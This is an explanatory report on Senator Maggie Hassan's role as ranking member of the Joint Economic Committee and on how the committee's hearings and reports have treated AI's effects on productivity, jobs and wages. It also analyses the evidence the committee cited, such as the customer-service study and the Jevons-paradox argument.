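# Maggie Hassan's work on AI and the economy at the Joint Economic Committee

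## What is the Joint Economic Committee, and what had its Democrats said about AI before Hassan led them?

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, is the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee (JEC) in the 119th Congress, the senior member from the party that does not hold the chair. The committee brings senators and representatives together to study the economy and advise the rest of Congress. It cannot send bills to the floor, so its members can address artificial intelligence (AI) only through hearings, reports and bills they introduce elsewhere. In September 2023, before Hassan led them, the committee's Democrats published a brief on AI and American workers under an earlier chairman. The brief serves as a baseline for her later statements.

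### The committee and Hassan's place on it

Congress created the Joint Economic Committee in the Employment Act of 1946. According to the committee's *About* page, Senator James Murray of Montana originally wanted the federal government to guarantee full employment as a right. Congress dropped the guarantee from the bill but kept the provisions for a Council of Economic Advisers to advise the president and a joint committee as its congressional counterpart. A 1978 amendment changed the Act's aim from "maximum" to "full" employment and added other goals, including adequate productivity growth. Employment and productivity have therefore both been part of the committee's work for decades.

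The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gives the committee ten senators and ten representatives, with six members from the majority party and four from the minority in each chamber. It also requires the committee to reply each year to the Economic Report of the President, which the Council of Economic Advisers prepares. This reply is the committee's main yearly task. The JEC Minority (the committee's Democratic members and staff in this Congress) writes its own section, the Democratic response. The committee may hold hearings and hire experts, but no joint committee can send a bill to the full House or Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History and Authority of the Joint Economic Committee* (2015). Members who want a law have to introduce a bill in their own chamber, where other committees take it up.

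The chair alternates between the House and the Senate with each new Congress, and the ranking member comes from the other chamber. David Schweikert, a Republican representative from Arizona, chairs the committee in the 119th Congress, so the leading Democrat is a senator. Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, is vice chairman. Schweikert's office calls Don Beyer of Virginia the "Senior House Democrat" in *Schweikert to be Next Chairman of U.S. Joint Economic Committee*. Republicans hold twelve of the twenty seats and a committee report needs eleven votes, so they can adopt one without any Democratic votes. The eight Democrats can only add a dissenting or supplementary report.

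The Nashua Telegraph reported on January 8, 2025, that Hassan, who had sat on the committee since 2017, would be its ranking member (*Hassan to serve as ranking member of Joint Economic Committee*, 2025). Her term in that post runs until the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In her office's announcement, she named lowering costs as her focus, saying "We need to bring down costs for Granite Staters and Americans," and did not mention AI. Schweikert came closer to discussing AI two weeks later, when he spoke of "our willingness to knock down barriers to adopt technology" as a way to cut the cost of government.

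The Joint Economic Committee's *Rules from the 110th Congress* (2007), an older version of the committee's rules, give a fair idea of how much a ranking member can do. The chairman needs approval from either a majority of members or the ranking member for each item on the committee's program and for printing a factual report by the staff. Minority members can ask for staff to assist them. The ranking member has less say over witnesses, whom the staff choose under the chairman's direction after members have seen a list and made suggestions. House committees, however, ordinarily honor minority requests for particular witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*, and a House rule entitles the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing.

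Hassan doesn't need anyone's vote to act outside hearings. The Joint Economic Committee's *Press Releases* from autumn 2026 include Minority reports on diesel prices and drug costs, and letters from Hassan to the Secret Service and to Trump Mobile, the Trump family's telecommunications venture. They also include the results of her year-long investigation into romance scams on dating apps. AI came up there as a consumer protection issue, because she found that Tinder had gone years without updating most of the AI models it used to detect bad actors. Most of these releases are about living costs, fraud and the administration's spending.

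### Productivity, displacement and augmentation

In arguments about AI and work, labor productivity means output per hour worked. Displacement means that a machine takes over tasks or jobs from workers, and augmentation means that a machine helps a worker do a task better or faster without replacing the worker. Economists also call displacement "substitution" and augmentation "complementarity," the terms used in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026).

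Suppose that ten clerks at an insurer process 200 claims in an eight-hour day, at 24 minutes a claim. New software cuts the time to 12 minutes. Labor productivity doubles, from 2.5 claims an hour to 5. What happens to the clerks depends on how many claims come in:

| Claims per day | Clerks needed before | Clerks needed after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5 |
| 300 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 10 |
| 500 | 25 | 12.5 |

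If the insurer still has 200 claims, five clerks can do the work. If faster and cheaper service doubles its business, all ten keep their jobs, and if business grows more than that, the insurer has to hire. The software is the same in every row, so a legislator can't tell from the productivity figure alone which row the economy will match.

Bank tellers are the standard historical example. When American banks installed cash machines in the 1970s and 1980s, the machines took over the task of handing out cash, but the number of branches grew and total teller employment rose with it. Tellers spent more of their time explaining financial services. The Congressional Research Service adds that teller jobs later declined as banking moved online. It also notes that the people who lose old jobs are often not the people who get the new ones, and that they can suffer lasting falls in income and health.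 Wages tend to fall when a machine takes over the tasks that needed the most expertise, and to rise when it takes over those that needed the least.

### The Democrats' brief of September 2023

The Joint Economic Committee's Democrats released the brief *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Through Public Investment and Workforce Development* on September 11, 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared and days before a forum on AI in Congress. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a founder of the Senate's AI caucus, chaired the committee and issued the accompanying statement, which the Los Alamos Daily Post printed in *Joint Economic Committee Releases New Report On Artificial Intelligence*. Hassan was then an ordinary member of the committee. The brief does not mention her and presents the positions of the committee's Democrats at the time.

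The staff were openly uncertain about how AI would affect jobs. Their main worry was job polarization, in which employment grows in high-paying and low-paying occupations while the middle thins out. They reasoned that AI can most easily take over routine tasks, most of which are in middle-income jobs. But they also cited newer research in which AI tools sped up writing and narrowed the gap between experienced and inexperienced customer service workers, and they inferred, hopefully, that AI "may provide skills to grow the middle class." They noted that AI could also affect more complex occupations, such as chemical engineering and optometry, which does not fit well with polarization.

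The staff based their view of total employment on history. Past inventions, from the dishwasher to the internet, had made some roles obsolete without destroying employment overall. That is a reasonable starting presumption, but the brief contains no separate evidence that AI will follow the pattern. On who was most at risk, the staff cited an International Monetary Fund study, which estimated that 11 percent of women's jobs and 9 percent of men's were at risk of automation. Among women with only lower secondary education, the share was 50 percent. As the staff acknowledged, the study predated the recent advances in AI. It is therefore of little use for judging the effects of generative AI, which produces text, images or code and can attempt work that is much less routine.

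A chart in the brief used data from Stanford University's AI Index to show the share of job postings in each sector that asked for AI skills in 2021 and 2022. The national share rose from 1.7 to 1.9 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *The Economy*, and the share increased in every sector measured except agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. Lightcast's *Demand for AI Skills Continues Climbing* put the 2022 share at 5.3 percent in the information sector and 4.1 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. The staff took the spread of such postings as a sign that AI could affect jobs at every level of pay and skill. This inference is weak, because a posting for someone who can build or use AI shows demand for that skill but is little evidence of whether AI will displace an accountant or a cashier. Stanford HAI later reported that the share fell from 2.0 percent in 2022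 to 1.6 percent in 2023, partly because leading AI firms posted fewer jobs.

The staff almost certainly made a mistake when they wrote in the brief that AI could raise global GDP "by 7% each year." The figure probably comes from a Goldman Sachs research note published that March, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that AI could "eventually increase annual global GDP by 7%," meaning that a year's output would end up 7 percent higher than otherwise. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* page gives the gain as 7 percent over ten years. An extra 7 percent every year would nearly double the world's output in a decade.

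### The customer-service study

The research behind the hopeful passage matters more than the brief's other evidence because it measured real workers using generative AI on the job. The staff did not name the customer-service study, but their description matches *Generative AI at Work*, which the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) had released as a first draft that April.

They followed support agents at a large American software company who answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. The company gave some agents an assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model. Trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best performers, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. It was designed to augment the agents' work, and they could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. On average, they followed 38 percent of them.

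Most agents who got the tool received it between late 2020 and early 2021, at different times, because the supplier had few trainers and the company had a limited budget. That staggered timing made a comparison possible. The economists estimated

y(i,t) = δ(t) + α(i) + β·AI(i,t) + γ·X(i,t) + ε(i,t)

where y is the number of problems agent i resolved per hour in month t, and AI equals one once that agent has the tool. The term δ absorbs whatever affected everybody in a given month, such as tax season. The term α absorbs each agent's usual speed, X accounts for time on the job, and ε is what remains unexplained. That leaves β as the effect of the tool. Without the controls for individual agents and their tenure, the gain looked like 24 percent in the revised paper. With them it was 0.30 extra resolutions an hour on a base of 1.97, or 15 percent. Managers had chosen who went first, which could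 have skewed the result, but a small randomized pilot pointed to effects of similar size.

The estimates changed slightly between versions. The November 2023 version, the closest in date to the brief, covered 5,179 agents and put the average gain at 14 percent, with 34 percent for novices and less skilled workers. The revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covered 5,172 agents and put the average gain at 15 percent, with about 30 percent for the same group. The most skilled agents resolved no more problems per hour than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Some of the improvement persisted during software outages, which suggests that agents had learned something and were not simply copying.

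*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents.

So the staff had good grounds for writing that AI can narrow the gap between workers, but much weaker grounds for saying it can grow the middle class. The economists warned that they had no data on wages, total demand for labor or whom the company hired, and that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by building systems that replace them. If the number of customers stays the same, a 15 percent gain means that 87 agents can do the work of 100. Also, 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, so the study is weak evidence for claims about the American middle class.

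### What the Democrats recommended

The brief's firmest recommendation was to fund education and retraining. It argued that the federal government had invested heavily in AI research but had done far less to prepare workers, and it called for an effort on the scale of the space race. It noted that after the Soviet Union's early successes in space, the National Science Foundation spent the equivalent of over $5 billion on teachers and classrooms, and Congress provided the equivalent of more than $10 billion for science education through the National Defense Education Act.

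To show that retraining could work, they cited research by the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm BCG, which found that 95 percent of at-risk American workers could retrain for jobs that paid at least as well and offered room for growth. The research also projected that companies could profitably retrain only 25 percent of these workers, while government programs or incentives could reach 77 percent at a net benefit. This gap is the brief's best argument for public spending, though it rests on projections of what workers could do, without a record of how many had retrained.

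The staff also proposed tax policies that would encourage companies to help workers use new technology "instead of replacing workers with technology." This recommendation deals most directly with whether technology helps or displaces workers, but the staff gave it only one sentence and didn't specify a rate, credit or eligible expense.

The rest concerned AI development more than employment. The Democrats supported the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill, co-led by Heinrich, to give academic researchers access to shared AI resources. They also wanted smaller firms to have access to AI tools so that a few technology companies would not dominate. They called for a consortium with allied countries, a public education campaign, and federal work with technologists on safe and ethical AI. They proposed no new income support for people who lose jobs to AI, and no new federal effort to count those jobs.

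Heinrich returned to the economics of AI at a committee hearing in June 2024. He stayed on the committee when Republicans took the chair in 2025, and is now one of the three Democratic senators who serve alongside Hassan.

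## What did Hassan say about AI, productivity and jobs at the committee's hearings?

Hassan has said little about AI at the committee's hearings, and she has made no prediction on record there about jobs or wages. She spoke about AI most directly in April 2025, when she supported using it to find fraud in government programs. When the committee turned to factory productivity two months later, she talked about computer chips, permits, research funding and tariffs, but not AI, which others discussed. Schweikert has used the same hearings to argue that AI can make up for an aging workforce and ease the federal debt.

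### June 2024: AI and economic growth

On June 4, 2024, the committee held a hearing on whether AI could speed up growth and improve government. Heinrich still chaired the committee, but Schweikert, then vice chairman, presided. The transcript, the Joint Economic Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), lists Hassan among the senators present but contains no remarks by her, and none of the written questions it lists are hers.

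Brian Miller, a hospital doctor and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, testified that labor productivity in hospitals had been flat or falling in most of the past 25 years. He suggested that a radiologist who reads 10 scans an hour might read 12 or 14 if software marked the areas of concern first. That would be a gain of 20 to 40 percent, though the example was hypothetical. He wasn't worried about AI displacing workers. He said the country was short of 78,000 registered nurses and 68,000 primary care doctors, and that a primary care doctor would need an estimated 26.7 hours to finish a day's tasks. If those figures are right, medicine has enough unmet demand to absorb a large rise in productivity without job losses, which is not true of every industry.

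Ayanna Howard, the dean of engineering at Ohio State University, expected AI to create some jobs, augment others and eliminate others. She said that employers were too quick to hire new people with AI skills when they could train their existing staff. By "AI literacy" she meant teaching everyone to use AI in their own work, without needing to make them programmers. The committee's Democrats had recommended similar retraining in 2023.

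Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, gave the hearing's main growth estimate. He said AI could add 1.2 percent a year to GDP at the low end. If he meant extra growth every year, output would be about 13 percent higher after a decade, nearly double the 7 percent that Goldman Sachs had estimated. Thierer acknowledged that the forecasts "vary widely."

### April 2025: AI against fraud

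The U.S. Congress' *Reducing Waste, Fraud and Abuse Through Innovation* (2025) records Hassan's first hearing as ranking member, held on April 9, 2025, on how AI and data could make government more efficient. She said the subject had "a lot of bipartisan potential." New technologies and better data analysis could "help an investigator identify potential fraud, or a caseworker streamline an application process," she said, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Ranking Member Hassan Highlights Bipartisan Ways to Cut Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*.

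In both of her examples, tools help workers rather than replace them. She then criticized the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation under Elon Musk, for "reckless actions." She also objected that the administration had fired 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate fraud inside federal agencies. In her view, the government was getting rid of the people better tools were supposed to help.

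Hassan asked mostly about sharing data. She introduced Andrew Cannarsa, the Democrats' witness, who ran the council that represents more than 70 federal inspectors general. She asked him how inspectors general were already working together, for instance against criminals who used several shell companies to defraud small business loan programs. Cannarsa pointed to the pandemic, when a central committee of inspectors general found clusters of suspicious claims for business loans and unemployment benefits.

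Hassan then asked how Congress could make such cooperation easier while protecting privacy. Cannarsa wanted the pandemic committee's analytics center to cover all federal programs, so that agencies could match records in one place without negotiating a separate agreement each time. A clip on Dailymotion shows Hassan replying that, as a governor, she had found it hard to get enough staff for this kind of work. Cannarsa gave the example of the center helping one inspector general screen about 2,400 pension plans for risk, which led the government to recover more than $165 million. Congress had given the whole pandemic committee $120 million for five years. That is a strong return, but it comes from one of the center's successes, and Cannarsa didn't separate AI's contribution from that of ordinary data matching.

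Hassan mentioned AI by name in her question to Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. She asked which areas of government had the most potential to reduce fraud with advanced technology, "including AI." Thomas recommended more transparency in payment systems and a shared center for fraud analysis, but didn't single out a program. He stressed that software can only flag suspicious payments, which a human analyst still has to investigate.

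GAO estimated that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, counted about 2,100 uses of AI across 41 federal agencies but found only 17 working systems aimed directly at fraud, waste and abuse. Thomas also gave the committee a reason to be careful about turning to AI first. The Small Business Administration had used a simple set of rules, without AI, to find $4.7 billion in pandemic loans that went to ineligible borrowers or unauthorized uses.

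Miller, who testified again, wanted software to go well beyond helping caseworkers and decide who is eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Humans would review the decisions at first, then audit them, and eventually the review would become "fully autonomous." Thomas was more doubtful, telling another member that existing AI could not make error-free decisions without human involvement. The disagreement bears directly on the future of caseworkers' jobs, but Hassan didn't address it. In the hearing video that Forbes posted, she told the witnesses she had missed all their testimony except Cannarsa's, and she had time for only a few questions.

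### June 2025: factories, permits and tariffs

On June 5, 2025, the committee held a hearing on what was keeping American factories and supply chains from becoming more productive. Hassan said that she and Schweikert agreed fully on the problem and "probably agree on about 80 percent of the solution," according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Barriers to Supply Chain Modernization and Factory Productivity Enhancements* (2025). She didn't mention AI in her opening statement or her questions.

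Hassan began by saying that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor factories and authorizes research spending, had brought new money into manufacturing, including in New Hampshire. She also credited the energy tax cuts in the Inflation Reduction Act and the spending in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law.

Hassan's favorite example was a group of companies and universities in Manchester, New Hampshire, developing ways to manufacture human organs from living tissue. The group had received help through the CHIPS and Science Act and worked in the city's old textile mills. Hassan told Schweikert that the technology could one day provide him with a new kidney, and invited him to visit. Her account of a new industry moving into mills that the textile industry had left was the closest she came to discussing how technology changes employment. She gave no figures for jobs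 lost or created.

She then argued for faster permits, and asked Sujai Shivakumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Democrats' witness, how to remove the delays. He said that accepting CHIPS money could delay a factory. Chip companies had already planned for state and local environmental rules, but federal money also made their projects subject to the National Environmental Policy Act, a law from around 1970 that requires agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions. He said the reviews could add four or five years and each year of delay cost a company about another billion dollars, so the delay could cost roughly as much as the subsidy was worth. Chip technology also advances about every two years, so a factory that opened four years late would be two generations behind.

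Hassan argued against the administration that President Trump's "erratic tariffs" were slowing investment in manufacturing, and that cuts to research would leave the country less able to invent new technology and make it at home. She warned that China would "fill the gap" if Americans abandoned science. She didn't put these points in terms of output per hour, but companies raise productivity largely by buying better equipment and using new ideas, so anything that discourages either one will tend to slow productivity growth.

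Two witnesses backed her on tariffs. Yossi Sheffi, who directs the Center for Transportation and Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that supply chain managers could cope with almost any tariff if it didn't change. "But don't change it every other Friday, please," he added. He said that companies stop investing and hiring when they can't predict their costs. Shivakumar noted that tariffs on aluminum had just doubled to 50 percent, which raised costs for companies that make chipmaking tools. Neither witness estimated how much the tariffs would reduce productivity.

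Shivakumar answered less directly when Hassan asked about the research cuts. He called American research "a huge advantage" that the country had to preserve, but he emphasized a weakness that predated the Trump administration. After decades of moving production abroad, he said, the country had lost much of its ability to turn research into products. Hassan agreed that schools and employers needed to work together more closely, and said that community colleges and high schools had started to do so.

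Others at the hearing discussed AI at length. Ron Estes, a Republican representative from Kansas, asked Sheffi how it could help bring manufacturing home. Sheffi said it could analyze more data, share information between departments that hardly talk to each other, and improve forecasts. He expected new factories to need fewer workers than old ones but still struggle to find enough qualified people, so he recommended trade schools. The professor told the committee that "AI may replace people like us," but he thought it would replace trade school graduates last.

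Patrick McLaughlin of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, wanted the government to use AI to build a database of the rules that cause delays, an idea that suited Hassan's interest in permits. His research had found that the buildup of federal regulation slowed economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, which left the economy about $4 trillion smaller in 2012 than it could have been.

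Hassan had told the committee that she couldn't stay, so she was probably gone by the time Shivakumar talked about retraining. He described software that would guide workers to a new career as a navigation app guides drivers, by showing them which courses to take and credentials to earn next. He gave the example of a woman who had managed a Dunkin' Donuts shop, where she handled payroll, customers and perishable stock. A chip manufacturer that was looking for those skills trained her for the rest of the job and hired her. Shivakumar gave no evidence of how many workers could make the same move.

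### November 2025: frontier technologies

The committee held another hearing on productivity on November 18, 2025. According to the notice from the Joint Economic Committee (2025), it would examine how technology could improve the quantity, quality or efficiency of industrial output, and which government barriers hindered this. The official summary, the Joint Economic Committee's *ICYMI* (2025), covers questions from Schweikert and three other Republicans but none from Democrats, so it doesn't show what, if anything, Hassan said.

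The witness closest to the Democrats in November was Ruth Whittaker, director of technology policy at Third Way, a think tank that promotes moderate policies. The Democrats had invited one of the four witnesses at each of the April and June hearings, and Whittaker was probably their choice in November, though the summary doesn't specify who invited her. In *Testimony of Ruth Whittaker, Director of Technology Policy*, Whittaker (2025) urged Congress to help small businesses use new technology and to support science. Both priorities fit what Hassan had said about research in June.

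Whittaker also sounded optimistic about jobs. She told Schweikert that disruption would probably come, but that "we have the tools that we need to address those disruptions." She said fear of disruption should not hold the country back from useful applications of AI. The summary includes no explanation of which tools she meant, which is the hardest part of the question, because a program that can retrain a few thousand workers may be of little use if AI displaces millions.

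Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at AEI, took his best examples of AI's benefits from medicine, where models trained on genetic data could speed up the search for new treatments. He accepted that AI systems had problems and left them to regulators, courts and legislatures. When David McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, asked about American leadership in AI, Rinehart named energy as the main near-term constraint. He also thought that AI made it much easier for small companies to enter a market. Whittaker's recommendation reflects a more cautious view, because it assumes that the technology won't spread to small businesses without help from Congress.

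The executives on the panel were confident about jobs. Niccolo de Masi, the head of the quantum computing company IonQ, said that everything his industry did created jobs, because its machines would solve problems that nobody can work on today. He was describing his own company's products, and new jobs in quantum computing would tell us little about AI's effect on employment elsewhere. Evan Beard of Standard Bots, a robotics company, said that manufacturers were struggling to find machinists, welders and assemblers. His company had to train robotics workers itself because there weren't enough of them. A robot that fills a vacant job displaces nobody at first, though it may later limit the number of openings.

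### 2026: scams and health care fraud

In 2026 the committee returned to fraud. Hassan and Schweikert led a March 25 hearing on foreign scammers, where Schweikert warned of "AI-driven scams targeting vulnerable Americans," according to the committee's *ICYMI*. Hassan pressed federal officials on their fragmented response, which left people unsure where to report a scam, according to her office's *Senator Hassan Secures Commitments from FBI & Department of Justice*. Another hearing, on June 24, dealt with health care fraud, as the committee's *Protecting Patients and Taxpayers* (2026) announced. Neither hearing was about AI's effects on workers.

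### How Hassan's view compares with Schweikert's

Schweikert starts from demographics. The number of young Americans entering the workforce is falling while the number of retirees grows, and he sees no quick way to change that. A higher birth rate would take decades to produce more workers, he said in November 2025, and the public would not accept enough immigration. The remaining option is to raise output per worker with new technology. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

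growth in output ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in output per hour

If an aging population reduces total hours worked by 0.3 percent a year, output per hour has to rise by about 2.3 percent a year for the economy to grow by 2 percent. If AI can deliver that, living standards can keep rising even as the workforce shrinks. This is the strongest part of Schweikert's case because it holds whatever one thinks of his politics. How much AI will add to output per hour is much less certain.

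He also hopes that growth will ease the federal debt, which he blames mainly on interest and health care costs. At the June 2024 hearing, he said the government had borrowed $101,000 a second over the previous year, or about $3.2 trillion. He asked Thierer whether AI "saves us." Thierer answered, "Well, nothing can save us," though he thought AI could make a major contribution.

A year later, Estes gave a figure that supports Thierer's caution. Citing official estimates, he said that 0.8 percentage points of extra growth would bring in $3 trillion more in taxes over ten years. That averages $300 billion a year, less than a tenth of the borrowing Schweikert had described, so most of the gap would remain. Schweikert therefore also needs AI to cut the cost of health care, and he has asked witnesses about wearable devices that could monitor patients and software that could write prescriptions.

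Hassan has not made a comparable argument about growth or debt at the hearings. She and Schweikert agree that better technology can reduce fraud, that permits take too long and that the country should manufacture more, but they disagree about how far the government should direct investment. Schweikert likes the research spending in the CHIPS and Science Act but worries about the factories. In June 2025 he said that advances in quantum computing could turn hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chip plants into "stranded assets," investments that lose their value before they pay off.

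De Masi's testimony that November weakened this objection. Schweikert asked whether quantum computers would make $100 billion of investment in existing computing obsolete, and de Masi said no. He expected quantum processors to work alongside ordinary chips, as graphics processors already do. De Masi sells quantum computers, so he had an incentive to predict that they would replace the older technology. His answer removes one reason to think the factories will soon be obsolete, though it doesn't prove that the subsidies are good value.

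Hassan considers the administration the more urgent threat to investment. Schweikert's list of obstacles is mostly regulations and interest groups that profit from the status quo, while hers also includes tariffs and cuts to research. The two lists are compatible, since a company deciding whether to automate a factory could be put off by a five-year permit review, an unpredictable tariff on the machines, or both.

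Hassan and Schweikert differ more in how much they have said about workers. Schweikert predicts that new technology will raise wages, and he has called displacement "important" while warning that too much worry about it could slow progress. His wage prediction needs more support than he gave it, because productivity can rise without workers sharing in the gain, and even the customer service study had no data on pay. In June 2025 he asked Shivakumar whether automation would help wages grow, and Shivakumar talked about competing with China. Hassan has offered no forecast at the hearings. She has dealt with displacement mainly in the Senate, where she cosponsored the AI Workforce PREPARE Act.

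## What do the committee's Democratic reports say about AI under Hassan?

Under Hassan, the JEC Minority has written mostly about tariffs, prices and the 2025 budget law. The 2026 Economic Report of the President has a chapter on AI, but the Minority's response mentions AI only as a reason the country will need more electricity. The response does not examine AI's effect on jobs or wages, and none of the ten issue briefs the Minority listed between September 15 and October 26, 2026, is about that subject.

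### The May 2026 response

Hassan opens the Democratic response, the Joint Economic Committee's *Views of Ranking Member* (2026), with a letter of about five pages that does not mention AI. She argues that President Trump raised prices with tariffs, made it hard for businesses to plan, and signed a budget law that favored the very wealthy. She wants Congress to roll back the tariffs, restore health insurance tax credits, expand Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices, and make it easier to build homes.

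The rest of the response reprints nine reports that the Minority published between April 2025 and February 2026. Four are about prices, two about the harm tariff policy has done to tourism and manufacturing, and three about the budget law. AI comes up in only one, a May 2025 defense of the clean energy tax cuts in the Inflation Reduction Act. The staff expected demand for energy to rise dramatically, partly because the country would need more infrastructure to lead in AI. They argued that the tax cuts would bring new power projects online, "underpinning the U.S. effort to win the global AI race."

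AI is a supporting point in that argument. The staff did not estimate how much of the new demand would come from AI, and the jobs they counted were in clean energy and manufacturing. None of the nine reports mentions data centers or automation.

A June 2025 report looked at particular occupations but did not discuss AI. The staff calculated how the tariffs and the budget bill together would affect workers in 2026, and found that a typical truck driver would lose $470, an assembler $580 and a retail sales worker $670. The calculation takes each worker's job and income as given, which is reasonable for a study of taxes. But the truck driver in the example earns about $70,000 a year, so losing the job to a self-driving truck would cost far more than $470.

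The committee also published a Joint Economic Report in 2025. In her 2026 letter, Hassan does not mention a Democratic response from 2025, and the oldest report she reprinted is about Medicaid and opioid addiction.

### The President's chapter on AI

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the fifth chapter of the President's report, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. The Council of Economic Advisers collected published estimates of how much AI could raise GDP. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate was near the bottom, at 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. The highest, from a Bank for International Settlements paper, was 20 to 45 percent over the same period.

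The council argued that the lowest estimates already looked wrong because AI-related investment added to GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This inference is shaky because spending on data centers counts toward GDP during construction, whether or not the centers later raise productivity. Acemoglu's estimate is for the size of the economy after a decade, when the building boom may be over. The council noted that its figure excluded productivity gains.

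The council called the evidence on jobs mixed. It cited one study that found falling employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service, and another that found no link between AI exposure and unemployment. A third found that employment fell in sectors where AI could directly replace workers but rose in others that relied on tasks AI could do. Overall unemployment was 4.4 percent in December 2025, but that average could easily hide high unemployment among young programmers, because they are a small part of the workforce.

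The council's main reason for optimism was Jevons' paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal increased the demand for it. If AI makes labor more efficient, employers may want more of it. The council said this would happen only if AI raises productivity substantially, the savings lower prices, and the lower prices increase demand enough to more than offset the labor saved on each unit.

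The third condition is the hardest to meet, as a simple version of the arithmetic shows. Suppose competition forces companies to pass on all their savings, and labor is their only cost. Then

jobs after = jobs before × g^(ε − 1)

where g is the factor by which output per worker rises and ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1 percent. Take the insurer with ten clerks whose software doubles their speed, so that g is 2. If ε is 0.5, the insurer needs about seven clerks. If ε is 1, it still needs ten, and if ε is 1.5, it needs about fourteen. Everything depends on whether ε is above 1, and the council gave no estimate of it for any occupation.

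Most of the council's examples of the paradox involved coal, irrigation water, lighting and roads. Its one example of AI and jobs was radiology, where employment was historically high even though some people had expected AI to replace the profession. The council also found reassurance in the history of farming, which fell from 43 percent of American employment in 1860 to 1.2 percent in 2015 while new occupations absorbed the workers.

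The report acknowledged that AI could break the pattern by working as independently as people do, or by raising productivity without creating new demand for labor. It largely left out AI that could perform every human task, the case where its historical comparison is least useful, though it noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aimed to build such a system or something beyond it.

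The policies in the chapter are meant to speed up AI. They include tax write-offs for data center equipment, faster permits, fewer state-level barriers and more electricity. The council proposed nothing specific for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

### The Republican section

The committee's Republicans discussed AI in Schweikert's *Driving Production Through Human Capital and Innovation* (2026), the fourth chapter of their section. He presents AI and immigration that favors skilled workers as parts of the answer to an aging population. His first piece of evidence is the customer-service study that the committee's Democrats had apparently relied on in 2023. The Democrats saw AI as a way to help less experienced workers catch up, while Schweikert uses the study mainly to show that AI raises output, though he also notes the equalizing effect.

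Schweikert is cautious about the size of the gain. He cites estimates ranging from almost nothing to 1.3 percentage points and concludes that it is hard to know how much growth AI can provide. He also presents two research groups as disagreeing, but both can be right because they measured different things. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at changes so far and found that the mix of occupations had not shifted much since AI's arrival. The Penn Wharton Budget Model looked at what may be exposed to change later and suggested that AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP. In his overview, *2026 Joint Economic Report*, Schweikert drops much of this caution and writes that technologies like AI "will make the workforce more productive."

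He expects AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, to disrupt trucking, shipping, law and accounting. He recommends avoiding "burdensome laws" and creating regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products with less legal risk. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets H-1B Visas, AI Red Tape in Yearly Economic Rundown* (2026) listed the advice against overregulating AI among the section's main proposals.

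Schweikert also wants Congress to be skeptical when unions and established businesses ask for rules that protect them from new technology. He objects to one law that kept federal money from port projects that would cause a net loss of jobs, and to another that limited certain funds to "human-operated equipment or human-maintained technology." The second restriction comes from the Inflation Reduction Act, whose energy tax cuts the Democrats defend in their response. The two parties might well disagree about whether the government should pay for machines that eliminate jobs, but the Democratic response doesn't address that question.

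### Electricity bills

The Minority's reports on electricity could also have led it to discuss AI. The Joint Economic Committee Democrats' *Annual Electricity Bills Are Up $100 Per Family Under President Trump* (2025) used federal Energy Information Administration data through August to project that the average household would pay about $100 more in 2025 than in 2024. It found increases in 47 states, including increases of at least 10 percent in ten of them.

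After the agency released figures for the whole year, the staff repeated the calculation. The average increase was $110, or 6.4 percent, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Families Paid Even More For Electricity Under Trump Than Previously Projected* (2026), which implies that a typical annual bill rose from about $1,720 to $1,830, or roughly $9 a month. Hassan called the result further evidence that "sky-high costs are continuing to rise."

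She blamed Trump, who had promised to cut electricity prices in half. The comparison shows that he had not kept the promise by the end of 2025, but not why bills rose, because a household's bill depends on the weather and how much power it uses as well as on the price. Neither announcement mentions data centers.

Data centers are an obvious possible cause of higher household electricity bills. The White House cited a forecast that AI data centers would grow from 4 percent of American electricity demand in 2023 to between 7 and 12 percent by 2028. The committee's Democrats had also connected AI with rising demand in May 2025, when they were defending the clean energy tax cuts. If data centers pushed up household bills, some of the increase might have happened under any president. That would complicate Hassan's account, but it would also link AI more directly to her chosen subject, the cost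 of living.

### Factory jobs

In her letter, Hassan writes that manufacturing lost more than 100,000 jobs during 2025. She attributes the losses to Trump's tariffs and the uncertainty around them, and does not discuss automation. The fullest case for her view is in an August 2025 report that the Joint Economic Committee reprinted in the response. By then, manufacturing had lost 37,000 jobs since April.

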